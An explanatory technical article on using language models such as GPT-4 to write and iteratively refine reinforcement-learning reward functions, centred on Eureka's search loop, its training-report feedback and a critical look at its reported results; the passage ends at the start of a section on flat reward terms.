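# Evolutionary search over reward functions written by language models

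## Reward functions and the problem of designing them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and giving it a number after each action. The code that computes those numbers is the reward function, and for most of the field's history a person wrote it. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of that work. The model writes a batch of reward functions, a separate agent trains on each, and the training results go back to the model as text so it can write better ones. This is a form of evolutionary search because it generates variants, tests them and rewrites the ones that did well. The problem of designing reward functions is older than language models, and researchers had stated it formally by 2010.

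An agent works in time steps. At each step it observes the state of its environment, which for a simulated robot arm might be the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and it picks an action. Its rule for picking actions is the policy, usually a neural network that starts out with random weights. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. Training adjusts the policy so that the sum of these numbers over an episode (one attempt at the task) goes up. Most algorithms count later rewards for somewhat less, so the quantity they maximise is

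$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and landing in $s_{t+1}$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, typically close to 1.

### Sparse and shaped rewards

A robot arm might have to learn to open a cabinet door. The obvious choice is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the door is open and 0 at every other step. It takes one line of code and matches the goal exactly. But the policy is close to random at the start of training, and random joint movements almost never reach the handle, grip it and pull it along an arc. Until they do, every attempt gets a reward of 0, which gives the learning algorithm no way to rank the attempts.

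A shaped reward also gives credit for intermediate progress. For the door, it might subtract the distance between gripper and handle, add a bonus for a closed grip and add the door's current angle. Each of these parts is a reward term. An early attempt that moves towards the handle then scores higher than one that moves away, so the agent can learn before it ever opens the door. Shaping can also express preferences about how the agent does the task, whereas the sparse reward scores all successful methods equally. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *TEXT2REWARD* that a robot can open a cabinet by the handle or by the edge of the door, and that using the handle is safer for both the furniture and the robot.

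With shaping, the designer has to get several interacting numbers right. Suppose an episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends as soon as the door opens. The arm gets 1 point for each step it touches the handle and 50 points for opening the door. With no discounting, an arm that reaches the handle at step 10 and opens the door at step 30 collects about 70 points. An arm that reaches the handle at step 10 and holds on until the episode ends collects about 190. Each reward looks sensible by itself, but together they give the arm that never opens the door a higher total than the one that opens it promptly.

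Designers usually find such mistakes by training an agent and watching it. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes this process for a simulated humanoid that should travel as far as possible. The designer starts by rewarding distance and finds that the humanoid flails its arms or rolls along the ground. The designer then adds a term for energy use or for an upright torso, adjusts the weights between the terms, retrains the agent from scratch and watches it again.

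*EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey as finding that 92% of practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal. The survey, published in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), covered only 24 people, 22 of whom had used trial and error. The 89% is harder to reproduce. When asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, four respondents said no, so at most 20 of the 24 (83%) had seen it. Thirteen had seen performance level off at an unsatisfactory point, and seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole.

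Booth and colleagues also ran a controlled study, which is stronger evidence than the survey. They gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent should eat as often as it can, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry and thirsty. In 53% of cases, the submitted reward did not encode the task, because in at least some grid layouts the best policy under that reward ate less often than the intended policy. One participant's reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. The cause was usually the same as in the door example. Most participants (83%) ranked the states from worst to best and assigned numbers to match, and only about 30% remarked on how rewards add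 up over time. Almost all of them shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn this task from the sparse reward.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed treating the reward function itself as something to optimise, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea in full. The version now in use is a restatement by Ma and colleagues, who define a reward design problem as a tuple of four parts, $(M, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A}, F)$:

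- $M$ is the world model: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rule by which actions change states.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the space of reward functions under consideration.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm. Given a reward function $R$, it trains in $M$ and returns a policy, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$.
- $F$ is the task score, which takes a policy and returns one number for how well it does the job. Papers often call it fitness.

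The goal is the reward function whose trained policy scores highest:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) still poses the same maximisation problem, in different notation. The 2010 original averages over a distribution of environments rather than using a single $M$, and its $F$ scores everything the agent does over its lifetime, including while it is still learning. A reward that speeds up learning therefore raises the score directly. When $F$ scores only trained policies, faster learning helps only if training stops before the slower learner has caught up.

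The agent trains on $R$, which gives it a number at every step. It has no access to $F$, which the designer uses afterwards to judge the result. For the cabinet, $F$ could be the share of attempts that end with the door open, though for many tasks a usable $F$ is itself hard to find. Using $F$ directly as the agent's reward may not give the best result. Singh and colleagues point out that if $\mathcal{R}$ includes that reward, the best member of $\mathcal{R}$ can by definition do no worse, and their experiments show that it can do better.

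In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate on the next step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The experiment tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned values to combinations of hunger and box status. In one condition, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function for that condition gave a reward of 0.5 or 0.3 for being fed and a penalty of 0.05 for ordinary hunger, but a penalty of only 0.01 for hunger while a box was half-open. The smaller penalty made opening boxes worthwhile before they held any food. The agent therefore learned to reach the boxes during the first half and was ready when food arrived. It ate more than an agent with the best reward function that depended on eating alone. The balance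 was delicate, since other reward functions in the set kept both boxes open even more of the time but led the agent to eat less.

Singh and colleagues describe reward design as two nested searches, with an inner loop that searches for a good policy for a fixed reward and an outer loop that searches over rewards. Each step of the outer loop requires a complete run of the inner loop.

In the inner loop, a learning algorithm can estimate a gradient, meaning the direction in which to nudge each network weight so that the return rises. The outer loop has no comparable guide when the rewards are programs, because no small step leads from a line that computes a distance to a line that checks whether the gripper has closed. Scoring a program also requires an entire training run, with random starting weights and random exploration, and $F$ returns only a number. If the reward were a smooth function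 of a few numerical weights and $F$ had a known form, one could in principle differentiate through the training run. For arbitrary code and a black-box $F$, the outer loop can only propose a candidate, train on it and compare scores.

Comparing reward functions by training agents on each one quickly becomes time-consuming, even on toy problems. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty with a simple table-based learner, training ten agents on each. With neural-network policies, each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, and they cut the set to 107 reward functions. At 3 minutes per agent, repeating the full comparison for one algorithm would have taken 108 days of continuous training, one agent at a time.

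Their results also show why $\mathcal{A}$ has to be in the tuple. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of the 5,196 rewards changed almost completely. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. One reward function, which subtracted 1 point in every state except the one where the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, was among the poor performers at 0.99, but its cumulative score was several times higher at 0.8. So a search of this kind finds a reward that suits a particular learner with particular settings. On this evidence, the default assumption should probably be that the reward does not suit others.

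### Search before language models

Evolutionary searches for reward functions go back at least to 1991, when Ackley and Littman used one in work on evolutionary biology. Singh and colleagues searched almost exhaustively, but exhaustive search only works when $\mathcal{R}$ is tiny. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, tried genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, alters and recombines them at random, and favours those that score well. Each program was a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty. With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved rewards beat the best one from the earlier brute-force search, because evolution could reach values that the brute-force grid had skipped. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the results slightly further, and adding two or four irrelevant random numbers slowed progress relatively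 little. A fuller paper with Andrew Barto and Lee Spector, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), presents further experiments in which evolved rewards beat the natural task reward.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small environment. Genetic programming relies on selection alone to separate relevant inputs, such as thirst, from irrelevant ones, such as a random number, and each such distinction takes training runs to establish.

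*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for wheeled robots, built by a group at Google, that makes the outer search manageable by shrinking the search space. People write the reward terms, and the search sets only their weights. The reward for driving to a goal had six terms: a constant penalty per step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, clearance from obstacles, and arrival. The system drew the first sets of weights at random, trained an agent on each, and measured how often it reached the goal. A gradient-free optimiser then chose new weights based on all completed trials. The navigation policies succeeded 26% more often than comparison methods in new buildings.

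Faust and colleagues applied the same approach to four standard simulated movement tasks, re-weighting the terms of each task's existing reward. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid should travel as far as it can, tuning the reward weights with one learning algorithm beat tuning the algorithm's own settings by 489% on distance travelled. This suggests that the hand-picked weights were poorly suited to that objective. But a weight search can only adjust terms that are already in the reward. If the template for the cabinet door has no term for the handle, the search cannot add one.

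### Templates and free-form code

Language models entered through the templates. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fixed the form of the reward in advance:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_{i} w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each residual $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$, the function $n_i$ turns that gap into a smooth penalty, and $w_i$ is its weight. If the goal is to raise a four-legged robot's body to a given height, for instance, the residual is the current height minus the desired height. People wrote the residuals, and GPT-4 was called twice to produce the rest. The first call turned the user's request into a structured description of the motion by filling in choices and numbers in a template. The second turned that description into code that set the weights and targets.

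Language to Rewards passed the reward to a planner instead of using it to train a policy. The planner computes a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again, so the user saw the motion at once and could ask for corrections in ordinary language. The system handled 90% of 17 test tasks, against 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made skills. It had no automatic outer loop, so revising the reward depended on the user's feedback.

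Later in 2023, Eureka (Ma et al.) and Text2Reward (Xie et al.) dropped the template, had the language model write the reward as ordinary Python, and then trained a policy on it. Eureka rewrites its best candidate over several rounds. With free-form code, $\mathcal{R}$ becomes more or less every program that can read the simulator's variables. A rewrite can change a constant, as AutoRL could, but it can also replace a raw distance with an exponential of that distance or add a new penalty for spinning too fast. The code can branch too, for example by rewarding progress toward the handle until the gripper has closed and the door's angle after that. Random edits would have almost no chance of finding a good reward in a space that large. A language model can search it because it has seen a great deal of code and can read variable names, so its first guesses are often plausible.

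The headline comparisons don't clearly show how much of the improvement comes from the free form itself. Ma and colleagues found that a version of Language to Rewards performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but far worse on complex ones, even though they had built its template from terms in the human experts' rewards where possible. However, the template method got 16 attempts per run, while Eureka got 16 in each of five rounds, with feedback between rounds. Xie and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because neither method received feedback from training in their main tests. They could apply the template approach to only two of their tasks from ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation problems, and it did about as well as free-form code on those two. It struggled on tasks such as pushing an office chair, where the simulator represents the object as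 a cloud of surface points, which the template could not describe.

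## One complete search, step by step

Eureka is the usual reference point for this kind of search. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the first fully automated version of the loop and describes several newer methods as building on it. One of Eureka's test tasks illustrates the whole procedure. A simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand, has to turn an object to a target orientation. When the object comes within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the target, the simulator sets a new target. The task score $F$ is the number of targets the hand reaches in a row.

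### The loop

The search starts from a prompt with four parts:

- **A general instruction.** It asks for a reward function that will help an agent learn the task and shows what the function's first line should look like.
- **The task sentence.** This comes from the benchmark where possible. For the hand it is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation".
- **The environment code.** A script extracts only the part that computes the agent's observations, which keeps the prompt short and cheap. For the hand, this code contains variables for the object's rotation, the target rotation and the fingertip positions.
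- **Formatting rules.** The function must use only variables that exist in the environment. It must return the total reward and also each reward term separately, so that a script can track the terms during training.

The prompt contains no examples of good rewards. From there, each round has five steps:

1. The language model answers the same prompt 16 times. The answers are independent samples, so they differ only by chance.
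2. A new policy trains from scratch on each of the 16 candidates, once per candidate. Every run uses the same learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), with the benchmark's default settings.
3. The search ranks the candidates by the $F$ of their policies.
4. A script writes a report on the round's best candidate, listing how each reward term and $F$ changed during training.
5. The best candidate's code and the report go into the next prompt, with a request for an improved version, and the model writes 16 new candidates.

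After the last round, the search returns the highest-scoring candidate from any round. But each later round starts from the best candidate of the round just before it, even if an earlier round produced a better one, and the prompt leaves out candidates from earlier rounds. Ma and colleagues kept only the latest best reward and its report because the model's context was limited, and they found that this worked well in practice. However, a bad round can set the search back. Liu and colleagues report severe swings in performance between rounds for methods of this type, and they blame rewriting the whole function each time, which can lose terms that were working.

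In evolutionary terms this is a very simple search, with one parent per round and no crossover. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class it as a greedy search and reserve "evolutionary" for methods that keep a population of rewards.

With 5 rounds of 16 candidates, one run of the search takes 80 trainings. A greedy search can get stuck near a mediocre solution, so Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task from independent starts, for a total of 400 trainings. Except in one ablation, they report results for the best of the five runs. They trained five more times with the best run's reward and reported the average performance. Each run of the search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

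In the published algorithm, a Eureka run makes 80 queries to the language model over five rounds, with the first batch as round one. A later paper, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), which introduces a competing method called CARD, counts 96 because it adds a first batch before the five rounds of rewriting.

### Crashing code

Some generated code fails as soon as it runs, for instance because it refers to a variable that doesn't exist. A method that wrote one reward at a time would have to stop and repair it. Eureka simply discards failures and relies on the rest of the batch. If each sample crashes with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability that all $K$ samples crash is $p^K$. Even if two thirds of samples crashed, a batch of 16 would fail completely with probability

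$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{16} \approx 0.0015$$

or about 0.15%. On average, five of the 16 would run.

The real crash rate seems to be much lower. The CARD paper measured an average of 17% for Eureka across 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, using a late-2023 version of GPT-4. At that rate, about 13 candidates per batch would work. In the same test, 48% of Text2Reward's first attempts crashed. Eureka's figure includes rewrites of code that had already run successfully, which probably explains some of the gap.

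But a task can be much harder than average. If the model misunderstood one environment's code and 95% of its samples crashed, all 16 would fail 44% of the time. In the original experiments, though, Ma and colleagues found at least one working candidate in the first round on every task.

A large batch also helps when some of the code runs but trains a poor policy, because only one of the 16 samples has to be good. A comparison with a single batch of 32 samples indicated that a large batch does not replace later rounds.

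### Three kinds of edit

Ma and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with a reward for the hand task. The first version had two terms, one for rotation and one for the distance between the fingertips and the object. During the search, the model changed a constant, changed the form of a term and added a term.

The constant was in the rotation term, which has the form

$$r_{\text{rot}} = e^{-\tau d}$$

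where $d$ measures the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target, and is 0 when they match. The model raised $\tau$ from 20 to 30, which makes the reward fall off faster as the mismatch grows. Reducing $d$ from 0.05 to 0.01 used to multiply this term by 2.2, and after the change it multiplied it by 3.3. The hand therefore had more to gain from the last bit of accuracy.

The distance term changed form. The first version added the raw distance to the total, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object. The new version was $e^{-10x}$, where $x$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. This is 1 at zero distance and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1, so the term now rewards the hand for getting closer and stays between 0 and 1.

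The new term was a penalty on the object's angular velocity (how fast it spins). The rewrite also gave the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The penalty is zero below a speed of 0.5, and above that it equals $e^{-5(v-0.5)}$, where $v$ is the speed. It therefore falls from nearly 1 just above the threshold to 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it barely penalizes fast spinning, despite its name.

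In a second log from the same task, the model added a penalty of the same shape, described as a way to discourage large angular velocities. The best score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after this addition. The loop selects candidates by score and has no step that checks whether a term matches its description, so a misconceived term can stay in if it happens to help or does no harm.

The term may also have made no difference, since each of those two scores comes from a single training run. When Gao and colleagues ran Eureka on this task with GPT-4o writing the rewards and trained the final reward five times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. The rise of 1.14 between the two single runs is not much larger than that standard deviation.

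### The human-normalised score

Task scores come in different units. The hand's score counts targets, while the score for a running robot measures forward speed. To average across tasks, Ma and colleagues used the human-normalised score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\left|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}\right|}$$

Here $F_{\text{human}}$ is the task score of a policy trained on the expert-written reward, and $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the task score of a policy trained on $F$ itself. A normalized score of 0 means the policy does no better than one trained on $F$, and 1 means it matches one trained on the expert-written reward. The name "sparse" is slightly misleading for some tasks, because $F$ can give a signal at every step, as it does when it measures a running robot's forward speed.

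*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) still reports this measure for the same family of tasks, as do Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' results for Eureka with GPT-4o show how the measure behaves, and the last column below is calculated from their published averages.

| Task | Trained on $F$ | Human reward | Eureka | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (run) | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
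| Anymal (follow speed commands) | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid (run) | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Quadcopter (hover) | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| Allegro hand (turn an object) | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| Franka arm (open a cabinet) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| Shadow Hand (turn an object) | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |

The average is 2.00, but the cabinet task supplies almost half of the total. Without it, the average is 1.19, so Eureka did not double the expert's gain on every task. Policies trained on the human reward opened the cabinet only 11% of the time, against 4% for training on $F$, so Eureka's gain on that task is divided by 0.07. Both success rates had standard deviations of 0.07 or more across training runs, so the denominator is mostly noise.

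Ma and colleagues had the same problem when one of their cabinet rewards got a normalised score of 11.98, so they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 for their headline average. The same limit would reduce the average in the table from 2.00 to 1.45.

### The 2023 results

The original experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's GPU-based robot simulator, and involved legged robots, a drone, a robot arm and single robot hands. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which two Shadow Hands work together, for example to throw and catch an object or unscrew a bottle cap. The expert rewards came with the benchmarks and were written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

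According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. That is 24 of the 29 tasks. In the body of the paper, Eureka is better than *or on par with* the expert reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which also adds up to 24. So the 83% probably includes some ties.

The 52% is an average of ratios, so it is a poor guide to absolute gains. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024), which describes a competing method, allows a rough check for the two-handed tasks. It reports that its method had an average success rate of 0.59 on the 20 tasks, 13% higher than the human rewards and 4% higher than Eureka. Eureka's average success rate was therefore about 5 points above that of the human rewards if those percentages are relative, or about 9 if they are percentage points. Either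 way, the improvement is smaller than the 52% might suggest.

The learning algorithm's settings favoured the human rewards, because they had been tuned to work well with those rewards and Ma and colleagues left them unchanged. However, Eureka picked its winner from up to 400 trained candidates using the same $F$ used to compare it with the human rewards. The benchmark designers may not have optimised for $F$ so directly.

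The result didn't depend entirely on GPT-4 or on Isaac Gym. With GPT-3.5, Eureka's scores fell but still matched or exceeded the human level on most of the Isaac tasks. On a humanoid running task in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, Eureka's reward led to a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. The paper also applies the method to harder problems, including training a simulated hand to spin a pen and a preliminary hopping test on a real robot.

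Later re-runs produced more mixed results. Gao and colleagues gave Eureka 80 candidates per task. With GPT-4o it fell short of the human reward on both running tasks, and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini its average normalised score was only 0.63. The 2023 results took the best of five runs of 80 candidates each, which may explain part of the difference. Eureka has done better on the two-handed tasks. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) reports that its own method beat Eureka on nine of the 20, matched it on five and did slightly worse on six.

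Researchers still use Eureka as a baseline, although much of the software it originally ran on is out of date. Liu and colleagues kept the original 5 rounds of 16 candidate reward functions, while *RDA* (2026) re-ran the method with GPT-5. NVIDIA has retired Isaac Gym, the simulator Eureka originally used, so *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* used NVIDIA's version of Eureka for the successor, Isaac Lab.

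### How the rewards compare with human ones

GPT-4 might have achieved good results by reproducing published rewards with minor changes, since many of the Isaac tasks are new implementations of problems that researchers have used for years. To test this on the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues took every step the agent experienced while training on a Eureka reward, calculated the values that the Eureka reward and the human reward would each assign to that step, and measured the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values.

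Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward trained a better policy. The cabinet reward with the normalised score of 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for Eureka's rewards to differ from them. They also see the negative correlations as signs of new design principles.

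The weak correlations are good evidence against simple copying. The stronger interpretation is less certain, because Pearson correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two sets of numbers. The cabinet reward is the sum of $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open, and two terms that never exceed 1. At $x = 0.39$, where the task counts as solved, the drawer term is about 2,400. A few steps with huge rewards can dominate the correlation, so two rewards could both favour opening the drawer and still correlate poorly.

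### Starting from a human-written reward

Many teams already have a reward function that partly works, and Eureka can use it in place of the first round's output. The code needs only light editing to return its terms separately. A policy then trains on this reward, a script writes the usual report, and the model proposes 16 rewrites. *EvoNav* (2026), a search for robot-navigation rewards, also starts from an existing reward. The model writes variations on a simplified version of the reward from CrowdNav++, an earlier system, and these variations form the first population.

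Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward on several two-handed tasks. They chose the tasks so that the human reward was better than ordinary Eureka's on some and worse on others. On every task, the search that started from the human reward outperformed both the human reward and ordinary Eureka.

In one task, one hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket, and the spout has to come close to the bucket. An agent trained with the human-written reward succeeded 11% of the time. That reward subtracted the distances from the fingers to the two handles and added a pouring term only when both hands were close to their handles. During training, the distances subtracted about 1.3 points per step on average, while the pouring term could add at most 0.5. The left hand's average distance was also too large to activate the pouring term. After one rewrite, the same distances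 would have subtracted about 0.3 points, and the pouring term could add up to 5. The success rate rose to 91%.

The other published example is a task in which one hand throws an object to the other. Writing $x$ for the object's distance from its goal and $\theta$ for its rotation error, the human reward simplifies to

$$e^{-(10x + 0.2\theta)}$$

and the rewrite simplifies to

$$e^{-(12.5x + 0.1\theta)}$$

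The success rate went from 33% to 64%. In its explanation, the model proposed to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but the new code halved the weight on rotation. This was probably a lucky mistake, because the task score depends only on distance and the original reward's rotation term was at best a distraction.

Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. Both examples fit that idea, since neither rewrite used a variable missing from the human reward.

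## Turning training statistics into written feedback

Eureka's rewriting prompt includes a training report that Ma and colleagues call "reward reflection." The name is a little misleading, because a script produces the report by filling a fixed template with numbers, and GPT-4 interprets them only when it answers the prompt.

### How the script builds the report

To make the written feedback possible, each reward function must return its individual terms as well as the total. The terms come in a dictionary, a Python structure that pairs names with values. The agent trains only on the total.

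During training, the script records the average value of each reward term at regular checkpoints, along with the task score and the episode length. In the published logs, the checkpoints come every 100 or 300 epochs, where an epoch is one cycle of collecting experience and updating the policy. The written feedback has one line per quantity, which lists about ten checkpoint values in order, followed by the maximum, mean and minimum. The maximum and minimum can fall between the listed checkpoints. In the log for the throwing task, for example, the highest success rate at any listed checkpoint is 0.25, but the maximum is 0.33.

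The labels in the log can be misleading. The task score is called "success_rate" or "consecutive_successes" even for a running humanoid, where it is a speed and can be negative. The log also records the values the code puts in the dictionary, which may differ from what each term adds to the total. In the Shadow Hand reward with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, for example, the dictionary holds the unweighted terms. In the kettle task, the human-written reward subtracts the finger distances, but the log lists them as positive numbers under names ending in "reward". The model therefore needs both the code and the log to work out how much each term contributed.

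### The rules for reading it

Below the numbers, the prompt gives three rules for interpreting them and asks the model to analyse every term before it writes new code.

If the success rate stays near zero throughout training, the model must rewrite the whole reward function. Policy training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent has tried. If no attempt has succeeded, the curves for the reward terms describe behaviour far from the goal, and they give no evidence that any term leads the agent to it. A small change to one weight would probably produce another policy that stays far from the goal.

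This rule is crude, because good terms in bad proportions can also produce a score of zero. In the kettle log, the success rate never rose above 0.01, so under the rule, GPT-4 should have rewritten the whole reward. Instead, it kept all three terms and changed their shapes and weights, and the edited reward reached 91%. The human reward averaged 11% over its final evaluation runs, so the logged run was also worse than usual. With different random starting weights, the same reward might have produced a different report and triggered a different rule.

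If a term's values are nearly identical throughout, the rule is to change its scale or temperature (the constant inside an exponential), rewrite it or drop it. The reason lies in how PPO learns. It makes an action more likely when the action led to more reward than expected, a difference known as the advantage:

$$A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted reward collected from step $t$ onwards, and $V(s_t)$ is a learned estimate of what the policy usually collects from that state. Suppose a term pays the same amount at every step whatever the agent does, and that episodes have a fixed length. It then adds the same constant $C$ to both quantities:

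$$(G_t + C) - (V(s_t) + C) = A_t$$

The constant cancels, so the term has no influence on which actions the agent learns.

Changing the temperature can make a reward term useful when its value is stuck near zero. For example, if the mismatch $d$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 in early training, $e^{-20d}$ never exceeds 0.0025, and the log shows a flat line at zero. With a constant of 2 instead of 20, the same mismatches give values from 0.37 to 0.55, so reducing $d$ noticeably increases the agent's reward. Eureka's formatting rules require a separate named temperature for each transformed term, so this edit changes only one number.

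If one reward term varies much more than the rest, the language model must rescale it, because PPO receives only the sum. Suppose a speed term varies between 0 and 200 and a posture term between 0 and 1. A gain of 1% of the speed range adds 2 points, more than the posture term can ever add, and random variation in speed will hide most of the effect of posture. A term's size alone doesn't matter, since a term that always equals 500 would cancel like any other constant.

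Later work still uses this format, with changes. Gao and colleagues kept Eureka's lists but softened the advice, telling the model only that an unusually large or small term may not help learning. *ICPL* (2024), a method based on preferences between policies, puts the term statistics for a good and a bad reward in the same prompt. Liu and colleagues have the model compare the last round with the best earlier design and forbid it to write code during the analysis. In *R2E* (2026), Chang, Liu and colleagues make rescaling a separate role. A "Guardian" prompt has the model take the best reward so far, look for imbalanced terms and oscillating actions, and make conservative corrections. In the Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT reads the statistics for both candidates in a round and decides how to construct the next ones,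 with no fixed rule for choosing the parent.

### A worked example

One of Eureka's published logs comes from the task of making a humanoid run as fast as possible. In the round before, a term called "track_reward" had been 0 at every checkpoint. GPT-4 dropped it and wrote a reward with two terms,

$$R = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. The next report contained these values, among others:

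| Quantity | 1st checkpoint | 2nd | 4th | 7th | 10th | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 6.33 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 | 235.50 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Task score (speed) | −0.05 | 1.18 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 85.50 | 123.72 | 135.18 | 136.41 | 142.11 |

The posture term barely changes and supplies less than 2% of the total reward by the last checkpoint, so the rules on flat terms and on oversized terms both apply. Between the fourth and tenth checkpoints, the speed term triples while the actual speed rises by about a quarter, so the exponential is also inflating small gains.

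GPT-4 wrote that the posture term had little impact because its values were near identical. It raised both temperatures and added a penalty on large actions, meant to save energy:

$$R = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5}$$

The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The edit weakened the posture term, but it weakened the speed term much more. Lowering the torso by 10 cm from its usual height used to reduce the reward by about 0.31 points per step, and now reduces it by about 0.01. At a speed of 3.67, running 1 metre per second faster used to add 67 points per step and now adds 0.46. The balance between the two terms therefore shifted towards posture, which was the stated aim.

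The log also shows that the speed reward was much higher than the average speed implies, which GPT-4 did not mention. A humanoid running at a steady 3.67 would receive $e^{3.67} \approx 39$ points per step from the speed term, but the logged average was 204. Most of that reward must have come from moments, or from simulated copies of the robot, well above the average speed. The old reward function heavily rewarded bursts of speed, and dividing $v$ by 5 weakens that incentive, which may be why the score rose. The energy penalty or chance could also explain the rise, since GPT-4 changed three things at once and each score comes from a single training run.

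### Why the score alone is not enough

Ma and colleagues report the terms as well as $F$ partly because $F$ does not show why a reward failed. Two cabinet rewards might both score 0, one because the arm never learned to approach the handle and the other because it reached the handle but didn't open the door. A reader can tell these apart from the term curves, since the distance term never improves in the first case, while in the second it improves but the door's angle stays at zero.

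The other reason is that how well a reward works depends on the algorithm that trains on it, as the changed rankings in Booth and colleagues' grid world showed. PPO with its default settings can fail to optimise a term that looks sensible, and the log records what the learner did with that term. Ma and colleagues judged the extra detail worthwhile after an ablation in which reporting $F$ alone cut the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%.

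Comparing the reward with the score can also expose a loophole, although Eureka's rules don't mention this. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. Their script adds a warning to the prompt when the average reward exceeds 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.

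Earning reward without success can be harmless, as when an agent has learned to fetch the key and open the door but not yet to reach the goal. On the KeyCorridor task, switching off the warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had been causing needless rewrites. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used three runs per setting and the complete system's average on this task ranged from 35% to 87% across their experiments. They did find that numbers alone helped less than numbers accompanied by a description of common failures, which suggests that the rules in the prompt account for some of the benefit.

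### What the curves leave open

Eureka's prompt treats a flat term as one that training cannot optimise. Its published logs contain flat terms with quite different explanations.

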